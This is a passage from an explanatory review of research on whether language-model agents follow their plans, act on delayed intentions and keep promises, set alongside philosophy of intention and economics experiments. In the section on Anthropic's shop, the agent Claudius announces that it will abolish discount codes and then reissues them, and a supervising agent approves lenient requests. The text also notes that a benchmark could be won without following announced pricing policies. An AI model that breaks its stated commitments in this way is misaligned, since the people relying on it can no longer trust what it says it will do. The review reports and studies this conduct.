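A developer can take the choice away from the agent by having software carry out the plan. Oota and colleagues had each model pick one of four kinds of plan, and a program then ran the matching procedure:

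- A *predefined* plan stays fixed from beginning to end.
- With a *sequential* plan, the model can rewrite the remaining steps after each result.
- A *hierarchical* plan splits the task into smaller goals and hands each to a separate worker.
- *Search* produces several plans, tries each one and keeps the run that a judge rates highest.

They also ran every kind of plan on every task, to see which worked best. The table gives DeepSeek-V4's success rates.

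| | No plan | Plan as text only | Predefined plan, enforced | Model's choice of plan, enforced | Best kind of plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Having a plan in the context window made little difference to success, and on two benchmarks the agent did slightly worse than with no plan. With the best kind of plan and software to enforce it, the success rate rose from 48% to 92% on household chores and from 36% to 44% on software faults.

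Better adherence can't fully explain this, because on every benchmark except SWE-bench, the best kind of plan for DeepSeek-V4 was search, which gets several attempts at each task. Oota and colleagues tested the effect of extra attempts by giving ordinary agents three and having the same judge pick the best run. Search was still ahead by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points on WebArena, depending on the model, so extra attempts explain only part of the gain.

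The predefined plan comes closest to isolating the effect of adherence, because the software only holds the agent to what it wrote. Compared with leaving the plan as text, this raised DeepSeek-V4's score by 8 points on ALFWorld and lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Gemma's score on ALFWorld rose far more, from 15% to 52%. A weak agent may benefit from being unable to depart from its plan, while a stronger one loses the chance to correct a plan that isn't working.

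An enforced plan can also remain unfinished. DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans on ALFWorld had about 13 steps, and the agent completed the whole plan within its budget in only 37% of tasks. Yet it solved 84% of tasks, so in nearly half of all tasks it must have reached the goal with part of the plan undone.

### Following a bad plan closely

Models weren't good at choosing which kind of plan to use. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, success stayed about the same, so there was no reliable sign that models matched their plans to the tasks. Another model's ratings of the plans barely predicted which ones would succeed (the correlation never exceeded 0.18).

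An experiment with auctions separates this problem from poor adherence. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models bid against each other in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best policy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth $30 and you bid $27. If the highest rival bid is $25, you win and pay $25, as you would have with a bid of $30. If the highest rival bid is $28, you lose an item you could have bought at a profit of $2.

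Each model wrote a short plan just before bidding. All four tended to bid too low, by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 depending on the model. The most common plan was to bid slightly below the item's value to leave room for profit. That makes sense when winners pay their own bid, but in this auction they did not.

The models mostly bid as they had planned. When a plan named an amount, the correlation between that amount and the actual bid was between 0.97 and 0.99 in each of the four models. This is not conclusive, because values ranged from $0 to $49 and both the plan and the bid follow the value. The correlation would be about 0.98 even if bids typically missed the planned amount by $3, which is about as large as the average bidding error. Better evidence is that 83% to 98% of bids were above, below or equal to the value as the plan had indicated, so most of the underbidding was already in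 the plan.

Following a plan is much easier here than in a repair job, because the plan concerns one number and the model writes that number a few words later, before anything else happens. Zhu and colleagues also didn't alter the plans to see whether the bids would change too, so a tendency to underbid could have produced both the plans and the bids.

A better explanation of the auction did improve the bids. When the instructions described what happens if a bidder wins and if they lose, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.29. The plans stated the payment rule in 33% of cases both before and after this change. Someone reading them would have learned what the model was about to bid, but not whether it now had better reasons for its bid. Zhu and colleagues chose older models that still made mistakes, since more capable ones already bid close to the right amount.

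### Plans that developers supply

Many coding agents' instructions include a plan. The standard plan has four phases: search the code for the fault, write a test that reproduces it, patch the code, and check that the patch works. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs of one such agent with four models, and compared the standard plan with no plan and with six variations.

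They scored compliance from three fractions:

- *Coverage* is the share of the plan's phases that appear somewhere in the run.
- *Order* is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- *Fidelity* is the number of phases in the plan, divided by that number plus any other kinds of phase that the agent added.

The overall score is the cube root of their product:

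compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

In one run, the agent spent three steps looking through the code, patched it and submitted the result without any tests. It completed two of the four phases, so coverage is 0.5. Those two came in the right order, but the denominator is still four, so order is also 0.5. It added nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The score is

(0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.63.

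Another agent went through all four phases but tried to reproduce the fault before looking at the code. Its order score is 0.75, and its overall score is 0.91 if it added no other phases. Neither agent fixed the fault, and both would have failed Oota's test outright. Much the same behaviour can therefore produce both a high average compliance score and a low rate of completed plans.

Scoring phases is at least more reliable than scoring individual steps. When two of the researchers classified 320 actions by hand, their agreement with each other and with the program was 0.99 on a scale like the one Oota's team used. It is easier to tell that an agent is editing code than that it has carried out a particular line of its plan.

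### What the plan changes

Liu and colleagues compared agents with and without the plan, which is close to the test of binding effect that the repair example requires. The plan's effect depended on the model. Without a plan, Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still mostly went through the four phases in order. GPT-5 mini followed only some of them, often without reproducing the fault, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 largely just found the fault and patched it. The plan therefore mostly described what Devstral-small would have done anyway, but it added work that the DeepSeek models would otherwise have skipped.

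All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and much larger for DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan less than any other model. A plan can evidently help an agent that doesn't follow it closely.

Compliance was also associated with success in some models but not in others. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more in the runs where they fixed the fault. GPT-5 mini complied slightly less in such runs, though the difference could be due to chance. It tended to skip the reproduction test on easy faults and do the full routine on hard ones, so its most compliant runs were often on faults it couldn't fix.

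Because a plan at the top of the context window competes for the model's attention with everything the agent adds below it, the researchers inserted the standard plan again every five steps. With these reminders, all four models fixed more faults, but only DeepSeek-V3's compliance score rose, and the others stayed about the same. The reminders may have kept agents from drifting into irrelevant parts of the code. The compliance score wouldn't reflect this if the agents were looking through files either way.

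When Liu and colleagues supplied a plan that left out the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests less often than they did with no plan, and they fixed notably fewer faults. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out checking the patch. The researchers conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none. An agent with no plan falls back on the routine it learned in training, while an incomplete plan interferes with that routine without replacing it.

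The evidence for DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. It also did much worse with incomplete plans, but in 349 runs without the reproduction phase it wrote tool requests in the wrong format, which eventually ended the run. The same happened in 413 runs when the researchers added a harmless final step of summarising the changes. Any change to its instructions seems to have disrupted this model, whether or not the new plan was worse.

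The models didn't follow every bad instruction. One version of the plan put the patch before the reproduction test. Devstral-small mostly kept writing the test first, which lowered its compliance score, and it fixed somewhat fewer faults than usual. DeepSeek-V3 often followed the new plan and fixed 196 faults instead of 191, a negligible difference.

Agents may comply less on unfamiliar work. Average compliance was 13% lower on 31 faults from a harder benchmark that models are less likely to have seen in training. Some of the compliance on the familiar benchmark may therefore come from models having learned the same routine from it. With so few faults, though, the size of the drop is uncertain.

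### When is it right to depart from a plan?

These scores treat every departure as a failure, but some departures are improvements. After repeating the experiment to reduce the influence of luck, Liu and colleagues still found between 4 and 16 faults per model that the agent fixed only when it had no plan. The standard plan had told it to write a test that reproduced the fault. It wrote a wrong test, then went round in circles trying to produce a patch that would pass. Without the plan it skipped the test and patched the code correctly. (It may have remembered the fix from its training data, in which case skipping the test would be less useful on new faults.)

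Bratman's account of intention allows agents to reconsider a decision, although the default is not to. Philosophers disagree about when they should.

Richard Holton takes resolutions to be intentions that people form partly to defeat temptations they expect to have later. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he argues that a person is weak-willed if she unreasonably gives up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat. A clear case is someone who resolves to work this evening and then goes out because going out looks more fun. But it can also be a fault to persist. If someone resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and after a day her thirst is far worse than she had imagined, it would be stubborn to carry on.

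This distinction is useful for agents even if they have no desires to resist. Developers put a checking phase in the plan largely because models tend to submit patches too early. If an agent skips the check because the patch looks right, it does what the phase was meant to prevent. But an agent that gives up on a reproduction test because the fault appears only on hardware it can't use has met an obstacle the plan didn't allow for. Liu's formula deducts the same amount in both cases.

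Bratman suggests looking at the question from the end of the plan. Hinchman explains this idea in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention* with a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you very sick for a while but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account before noon. Most people think they couldn't form the intention, because they know that by noon they would have no reason to drink.

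According to Bratman, the toxin case differs from ordinary temptation in what you would regret. A dieter expects to regret accepting a dessert and to be glad if she refuses it. Someone who leaves the toxin alone expects no regret, and would regret drinking it. An intention should therefore withstand a change of mind that you would later regret, but not one that you would later endorse.

Hinchman broadly agrees but thinks this condition is too strong. Any action can have unforeseen consequences, so a person can regret a sensible decision. It matters only whether she expects to regret the decision as unreasonable, given what she knew. The same correction applies when we judge agents by their results. Even if an untested patch works, skipping the test was a bad decision if the agent had no good reason to be confident that it would.

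### Bold and cautious agents

Computer scientists ran experiments on how often an agent should reconsider its plans long before language models existed. They used belief-desire-intention agents, a kind of software that keeps a separate record of what it has decided to do. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) traces this approach to the agent design by Bratman and his co-workers.

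Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents with different degrees of commitment to their plans in a simulated grid where holes appeared and disappeared. An agent scored points by reaching a hole before it vanished. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious ones reconsidered at every opportunity. The grid kept changing while an agent was thinking.

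Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because a bold agent would keep heading for a hole that had disappeared or ignore a new one close by. So no single level of commitment is best at every rate of change. Ideally an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it usually can't know that without reconsidering.

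In a repair job, the code normally changes only when the agent edits it, which favours boldness, or rarely reconsidering the plan. But the agent also learns as it works, and a test result can make the plan out of date by showing that the fault is in a different file. A sensible compromise would be to review the plan after surprising results, rather than after every step or never.

Language-model agents seem to be bad at recognising that a goal is impossible, which is one sort of reconsideration. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or finding beds for hospital patients. Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). They called a solvable task impossible just once in 1,440 attempts.

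Some of those attempts were by agents that acted step by step and could look at the current state at any time, but did so before only 7.3% of their actions. GPT-4o solved at most 40% of the solvable tasks this way, compared with 77.5% when it wrote out a complete plan in advance. The step-by-step agent could have written the same plan first and then carried it out, so working step by step can't have made the tasks themselves harder.

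Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compare these agents to the bold ones in the 1991 study, but the comparison is only partly right. A bold agent has a complete plan and sticks to it, which would have worked well in this experiment because only the agent's own actions changed anything. The language-model agents committed to one action after another without a complete plan and rarely checked their assumptions.

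The rules also made it hard for agents to discover by trial and error that a goal was impossible, because a single invalid action ended the run. About nine in ten of their unsuccessful attempts at impossible tasks ended this way. The researchers deliberately chose older models without training in long reasoning, so newer agents may do better.

### Throwing good money after bad

People often stay with a failing plan because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, participants decide which of two company divisions should receive research money, learn how it performed, and then divide a second sum between the two. They put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. If models have picked up the same habit from human text, having written a plan could make an agent keep following it when it should stop.

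In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini versions of this task. In the first version, the model had $20 million to divide in the second round. The table gives the average amount it allocated to the division that was funded in the first round.

| Who chose the division | It then did well | It then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
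| A predecessor | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

The model moved money away from failing divisions, and did so slightly more when it had picked them itself. This is the opposite of the human result. The version in which the model made the first choice is the most relevant to stated intentions, because the model had its own earlier decision to work from and that decision didn't keep it in a bad investment.

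In another version, two copies of the model discussed the second investment after the first had gone badly. They escalated in 99.2% of cases when they were equals and in 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. A gap this large would matter for systems in which several agents work together, but the published figures are inconsistent. The averages for the two groups imply an overall average of about 73%, but the table that reports them gives 48.7%. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

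In the last version, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than twenty years. His stock options depended on the division, and he was going through a divorce and paying for a child's college. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, not with a version of the story without these pressures, so it isn't clear which details mattered. The executive also had a financial reason to support the division, apart from his past decisions. The model had made no earlier choice in this version and was continuing the story of a man who had, so its allocation may reflect how such stories usually go more than how firmly a model holds to its own plans.

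## What happens to an agent's intention during a long task?

During a long task, a plan may stop affecting what the agent does. When the text nears the limit of the context window, the controlling program deletes or summarises some of it. Programs often start with the oldest text, which includes the plan the agent wrote in its first few steps.

Even a plan that stays in the window may make less difference to each new action as other text builds up.

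### Plans that stay in the window

Mehta and Datta (2026) tried to measure this kind of fading in *Plans Don't Persist*. They published the paper in June and revised it in October as *Plans Fade Fast*, withdrawing some of its stronger claims.

Their agent, based on Llama-3.1-70B, did the simulated household chores of ALFWorld. Early in each task, a message asked it to state its complete plan, including where it would go and what it would pick up. The researchers then fed the text of each run back into the model twice, once with the request and the plan in the history and once without them. Both versions contained the same actions and results. Mehta and Datta call this replay pairing. Before each action they compared the model's two hidden states, *h*₁ with the plan and *h*₂ without it:

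difference = 1 − cos(*h*₁, *h*₂).

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so the difference is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

Over 80 tasks, the average difference fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

The experiment behind this drop compared a model that always had the plan with one that never saw it, so it doesn't show what a model retains after reading a plan. In the June version, Mehta and Datta nevertheless took the drop as evidence that models don't carry a plan forward internally and have to reread it from the window. Testing this would require letting the model read the plan in both conditions and later deleting it from one, which the revised paper says still needs to be done. Mehta and Datta also didn't replace the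 plan with unrelated text of the same length, so part of the first, large difference may come from having an extra exchange at the end of the history.

The agent may also still be following its plan when the difference is small, because both histories contain the actions it took with the plan in view. If the agent has just picked up a dirty plate and walked to the sink, the model can guess the next step without reading the plan again.

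The difference doesn't always fade, either. In an exploratory test of Qwen3, a reasoning model, on 15 tasks, it grew over time to about 0.13. Reasoning models are hard to test this way because their traces often restate the plan, so copies remain after the original is deleted. Mehta and Datta withdrew their results from a second benchmark because of a similar problem, where plan text had reappeared in the history that was supposed to have none.

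If fading harmed the agent, reinserting the plan should help. On 30 of the household tasks, doing so repeatedly changed the number solved by no more than one. Periodic reminders helped coding agents fix more software faults, but those agents had a plan from the developer and much more text to work through.

### Deleting old text

Mehta and Datta also tested what happens when software shortens the history. Llama-3.1-70B attempted 30 household tasks five times under each of four rules.

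| What stayed in the window | Successful runs (of 150) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| The instructions and the last four messages | 33 | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| The same, plus plan reminders triggered by a probe | 37 | 24.7% |

Deleting old text cut the success rate by 35 percentage points, and agents that kept their plan did no better than agents that lost it. The deletion also removed most of what the agent had seen and done. A plan to wash a mug and put it in the cupboard isn't much use to an agent with no record of where it found the mug or which cupboards it has opened.

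This doesn't show that the plan was useless, because it might have helped an agent that still had the other information. To measure the plan's contribution, the researchers would have needed to delete only the plan. The small differences among the three shortened versions could easily be due to chance. Mehta and Datta recommend keeping a fuller record, including the goal, recent observations, important tool results and unfinished parts of the task.

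### Remembering to act later

Many intentions don't need to affect every step of a task. Someone who means to buy milk on the way home can forget about it all day, as long as she remembers when she passes the shop. Psychologists call this prospective memory, and they distinguish cue-based intentions, which an event should trigger (such as giving a colleague a message when you see him), from time-based ones, which are due at a certain time (such as taking a pill at nine). Time-based intentions are harder because the person has to keep checking the time, whereas an if-then plan can help her notice a cue.

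*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a psychological account that divides acting on an intention into four stages: forming the intention, retaining it, noticing when to act, and carrying it out. People can also fail after the last stage by repeating something they have already done. A language model can easily retain an intention as long as the text is in its context window, and its difficulty is mostly in noticing when to act.

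*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study prospective memory, into a test for agents. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it has to choose an ordinary activity, such as pouring coffee, and can also carry out any delayed task that is due. A delayed task may be due at a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00, or on a cue, such as booking an appointment when a slot opens on a website. Some cues appear in the story, but the agent sees others only if it checks the clock, its email or one of nine other sources. The list of available actions also contains decoys.

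Liu and Gabriel score the agent by F1, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. If *c* is the number of correct actions, *f* the number of false alarms and *m* the number of missed tasks, then

F1 = 2*c* / (2*c* + *f* + *m*).

Suppose ten tasks fall due and the agent acts eight times, six of them correctly (*c* = 6). It has two false alarms (*f* = 2) and four missed tasks (*m* = 4), so its F1 is 12/18, or 67%. An agent that did everything on the list at every step would miss nothing, but its false alarms would give it a low score.

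The best of eight set-ups, which let the agent switch on periodic prompts to check for news, scored 65.1%. This is the average over eight models, although the paper's abstract presents it as the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which actually scored 79.1%. When the software imposed a prompt every 30 minutes, the average fell to 57.8%, mainly because false alarms rose from 178 to 489 across the eight models. Reminding an agent that something may be due evidently makes it more likely to act, whether or not anything is due.

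Agents did worst when they had to look for the cue. No set-up completed more than 16.7% of the tasks whose cue was in a source other than the clock. The best one completed only half of the tasks the agent had learned about on an earlier day. But each model went through the same week only once per set-up, so small differences between set-ups mean little.

### A second task

People forget intentions more often when something else demands their attention. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) looked for the same pattern in o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt asked for writing that followed a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters or ending with a given phrase. Mittal then added other work, from trivia questions to a series of maths problems.

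The models followed 86% to 89% of the rules when writing was their only task. Adding a second task lowered this rate by 2% to 21% according to the abstract, and by 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points according to the paper's main table. The largest drop came when the models also had to solve five maths problems.

The kind of rule mattered more than the amount of work. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek-V3.1's success at ending with the required phrase fell by 50 points, but its success at avoiding certain words didn't fall. There were only six prompts for each kind of rule, so the exact figures are uncertain. Mittal's explanation is that the model could use a banned word at any point in the text, whereas the closing phrase becomes relevant only after the model has written hundreds of words about something else.

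When the prompt put the rule under a prominent heading and repeated at the end that the model should follow it, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. That was often higher than with no second task, which is suspicious. The new prompt also left out the original piece of writing, so the models had less to do, and the reminder may explain only part of the increase.

### Knowing something and acting on it

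When an agent fails to act, it may have lost the information or may not have connected it with the present situation. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures by testing for both on the same conversations. In one example, a user mentions that his cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things for a while, and then says that he has arrived. A good assistant would remind him to take the cello. In the comparison test, the user instead asks where the cello is.

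GPT-4o, now an older model, answered such direct questions correctly at least 98% of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But its rate of unprompted warnings fell from over 90%, when the conversation contained only the two relevant remarks, to under 40% at 100,000 tokens. The model could still retrieve the information when asked, but it often didn't use it otherwise. An engineer who asks an agent "What were you going to do?" could therefore get a correct answer even if the agent would have failed to act on that intention unprompted.

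Newer models gave many more warnings, but they also warned when the danger had passed. The table shows results for conversations of ordinary length. In the middle column, the user's last message also contained an unrelated request.

| Model | Warned when needed | Warned when needed, with another request | Stayed silent when the risk was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
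| GPT-5.2, most reasoning | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

Reasoning made GPT-5.2 far less distractible but not much better at staying silent. A model that warns about everything would score very well in the first two columns.

The cello's owner never asked for a reminder, so Zhang and colleagues made second versions of many conversations, adding a user request such as "give me a heads-up if I forget". On tasks about keeping track of objects and settings, the request raised GPT-4.1's rate of correct warnings from 57.4% to 100%. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, the rate rose from 31.5% to 80.6%. The researchers changed nothing else, so the request must have caused the improvement.

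A researcher would need the same comparison to measure the binding effect of a stated intention, but here the user made the statement. Mittal's formatting rules and most of the tasks in PM-Bench also came from someone other than the agent. These experiments show how well models carry out delayed instructions, but not whether an agent would do better if it wrote "I will remind him about the cello" itself.

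Zhang and colleagues also had a Qwen3 reasoning model solve a competition maths problem between the first remark and the moment to act. The model gave the warning in about 76% of cases after the shortest solutions (around 3,000 tokens) and 40% after the longest (around 50,000). Even among solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, it gave the warning more often when it had solved the problem (47.1%) than when it hadn't (37.8%). The researchers suggest that a problem beyond the model's ability leaves it with less spare capacity. But the problems it failed were different from the ones it solved, and its solutions to them may have contained more confused or distracting text.

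### Stores of intentions

Developers can have an agent write down its intentions, as people do when they don't trust their memory. In one of Liu and Gabriel's set-ups, the agent kept a to-do list of what it intended to do and when, and updated it at every step. The eight models averaged 62.8% with the list and 60.0% without it, and six of them improved. False alarms fell from 199 to 134, but the agents completed slightly fewer of the tasks from earlier days, which a list ought to help with most.

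A list that stays in the context window still relies on the model to read it correctly. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, moved more of the work of tracking intentions into ordinary software. Their program stores each intention as a record of the condition for acting, the action, and whether it is pending, done or cancelled. At every step, the model records new commitments and updates any that someone has rescheduled or cancelled. The program then selects the records that might be due, using a fixed rule to check times. The model can check email or other sources before it decides which actions to take, and the program marks those actions as done.

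Bei and colleagues built a similar store, but theirs records the aim and lets the agent choose the action when the moment arrives. If a user wants colleagues to have some slides after approval, the agent can decide how to share them once the approval comes. The store deletes a one-off intention as soon as the agent has acted on it, so that the agent doesn't repeat the action as people can. Both teams tested their stores on PM-Bench.

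| Model | Store | F1 without a store | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | Zhao and Wu | 67.7% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Zhao and Wu | 57.4% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Zhao and Wu | 39.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma-E2B | Zhao and Wu | 4.2% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bei and colleagues | 52.2% | 76.0% |

These gains are large and go well beyond what the to-do list achieved. Without a store, DeepSeek-Chat missed four of the seven tasks it had learned about on an earlier day, but it missed none with the store. However, the simulated week took 16.4 minutes with the store instead of 1.3.

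But Zhao and Wu's program does more than keep the intention. Some of the gains come from having the agent check the outside sources that its pending intentions depend on, which agents rarely did unprompted. A fairer test of storage alone would give both agents the same instructions to check. Everyone also used the same simulated week, so it isn't clear how well either store would work when people phrase their commitments less neatly.

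Ordinary memory systems, which save notes and look up those that resemble the current text, are less reliable. Six of them lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score to between 46.5% and 58.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that three of four such systems made GPT-4.1 worse at giving warnings. They explain that "I've arrived" doesn't resemble a remark about a cello, so the search misses the remark. The fourth system, the only one that kept important facts permanently in view, helped slightly.

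Bei and colleagues, however, found that every ordinary memory system they tried helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two teams may have given the agent without a memory system different amounts of the earlier text. If an agent can already see the whole week so far, a search that returns a few old notes adds little and may bring back plans that have since changed.

### The shop that brought back its discounts

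In a real deployment, it is much harder to tell why an agent did not do what it said it would. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It had a note-taking tool because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window.

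Customers talked Claudius into giving them many discount codes. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

Claudius might have lost the announcement from its window and never written it in its notes. It might have had the note but failed to connect it with the next customer's request, as GPT-4o did with the cello. Or it might have remembered the policy and granted the request anyway. A better memory would fix the first problem but not the last. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests, and also says that learning and memory were substantial problems. Its report doesn't include what was in the window when Claudius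 offered the first new discount, so nobody can tell from it which explanation is right.

According to a second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. It also gave Claudius new tools, including one for setting itself reminders, and added a second agent to act as its chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the shop eventually started to make money.

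Claudius hadn't necessarily become better at keeping to its decisions, since its instructions had improved and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals. The chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model, approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. While discounts fell, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the generosity had only changed form. Anthropic thinks one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure that required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Like the intention stores, the procedure meant that the agent no longer had to remember what to do unprompted.

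Newer models can run a simulated business for much longer. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. The benchmark scores only the final balance, so a model could come first without following the pricing policies it announced.

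## Do people and language-model agents keep promises made to others?

Claudius told its customers that it would abolish discount codes, then offered them again a few days later and faced no penalty. Economists call such announcements cheap talk because they cost nothing to make and nothing enforces them.

Standard economic theory predicts that people will break a promise of this kind if they gain by doing so. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) reports an experiment with a game that illustrates why. An investor can opt out, in which case she and her partner get $5 each. If she opts in, her partner can either keep $14 and leave her with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that pays her $12 unless it shows a one. If he rolls, she gets $10 on average.

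Suppose both care only about money and know this about each other. The partner prefers $14 to $10, so he won't roll. The investor foresees this and opts out, and they get $5 each instead of the roughly $10 each they could have had. A promise to roll doesn't change these amounts, so the investor should ignore it.

The argument doesn't apply when the speaker would want to keep the promise anyway. If a driver on a narrow road signals that she will pass on the right, the oncoming driver can believe her, because she would hurt herself by doing something else.

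### Promises between people

Charness and Dufwenberg had students in California play the game once. In some groups, the partner could first write any message to the investor. They also ran a version in which opting out paid each player $7.

| | No messages | Partner could write |
|---|---|---|
| $5 version: investor opted in | 56% | 74% |
| $5 version: partner chose to roll | 44% | 67% |
| $7 version: investor opted in | 23% | 47% |
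| $7 version: partner chose to roll | 25% | 49% |

Letting partners write messages raised the share who rolled by 23 to 24 percentage points, although in theory it should have had no effect. In another group, only the investor could write, and 39% of partners rolled, so receiving a friendly message wasn't enough to produce this increase.

Just over half of the partners who could write promised to roll. Of these, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of those who sent no promise. This 46-point gap is about twice the effect of being allowed to write. If being allowed to write made no difference to the partners who didn't promise, it must have raised the rate of rolling among those who promised by about 43 points. But partners chose whether to promise, so some of the 46-point gap may arise because trustworthy people promise more often.

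An investor who got nothing couldn't tell whether the partner had broken their word by refusing to roll the die or had rolled a one. The experimenters, however, could have seen who did what. Deck and colleagues (2011), in *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, prevented this with a double-blind procedure and got results statistically indistinguishable from the original results. Fear of an onlooker's disapproval therefore doesn't seem to explain why people kept their promises.

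Charness and Dufwenberg's own explanation is guilt about letting someone down. Let *q* be the partner's estimate of how likely the investor thinks he is to roll. If he doesn't roll, he disappoints her by about $10 × *q*. If *g* measures how much guilt he feels per dollar of disappointment, he will roll when

14 − 10*gq* < 10, that is, when *gq* > 0.4.

A partner who puts *q* at 0.4 rolls only if *g* is above 1. If promising raises *q* to 0.8, he rolls as long as *g* is above 0.5. On this account, a promise works by raising the other person's expectations, and the partner need not care about keeping his word for its own sake.

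The partners who rolled did think that investors expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages, they put investors' average estimate at 73%, while those who didn't roll put it at 45%. But a partner who has already decided to roll may assume that others can guess this, in which case his decision led to his belief.

### Keeping one's own word

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two explanations by switching partners. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena chatted in pairs, and then one of each pair was randomly picked to make the same choice, for euros instead of dollars. In 79% of cases, students promised to roll if chosen. Vanberg then gave half of the deciders a new recipient, who had chatted with someone else. These deciders knew about the switch and could read the new recipient's earlier chat. The recipients didn't know, so those who had received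 a promise expected just as much whether or not their partner had been switched.

| Share of deciders who rolled | Decider had promised | Decider had not promised |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient was the person they had chatted with | 73% | 52% |
| New recipient, with a promise from someone else | 54% | 54% |
| New recipient, with no promise | 52% | 56% |

People honoured their own promises in 73% of cases and promises a stranger had made in 54%, although they thought both kinds of recipient expected nearly the same of them. If they had only wanted to avoid disappointing others, the two rates should have been almost equal. When a recipient had received a stranger's promise rather than none, people believed that more was expected of them, but they hardly changed what they did.

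Chatting with someone doesn't seem to be enough to make people kinder to them. Deciders who hadn't promised were no more generous to their chat partner than to a stranger, though there were only 75 such cases and these deciders may have been unusual.

Vanberg's result fits the ordinary view that a promise is owed to a particular person better than it fits the idea that people mainly dislike having said something false. A student who wrote "I'll roll" and then didn't had arguably said something false regardless of who the partner was, yet switching partners removed nearly all of the promise's effect. Low-balling likewise stopped working when a different person made the second request.

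Vanberg also repeated the basic comparison without switching anyone. Communication raised the share who rolled from 51% to 74%, almost the same increase as in California.

The form of the promise matters too. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), partners could send only a bare, prewritten promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they did without messages. Choosing a prewritten sentence may not feel much like giving one's word, or the investor may not find it convincing. Charness and Dufwenberg read their results as mainly supporting the view that people keep promises to avoid guilt about disappointing others, so the disagreement with Vanberg remains open.

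### Promises that experimenters wrote for the models

Computer scientists have put language models in similar situations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six standard games, with three to five players:

- *Diner's Dilemma*: diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish.
- *El Farol Bar*: going out pays $10 if fewer than half of the players go, but costs $5 otherwise. Staying at home pays nothing.
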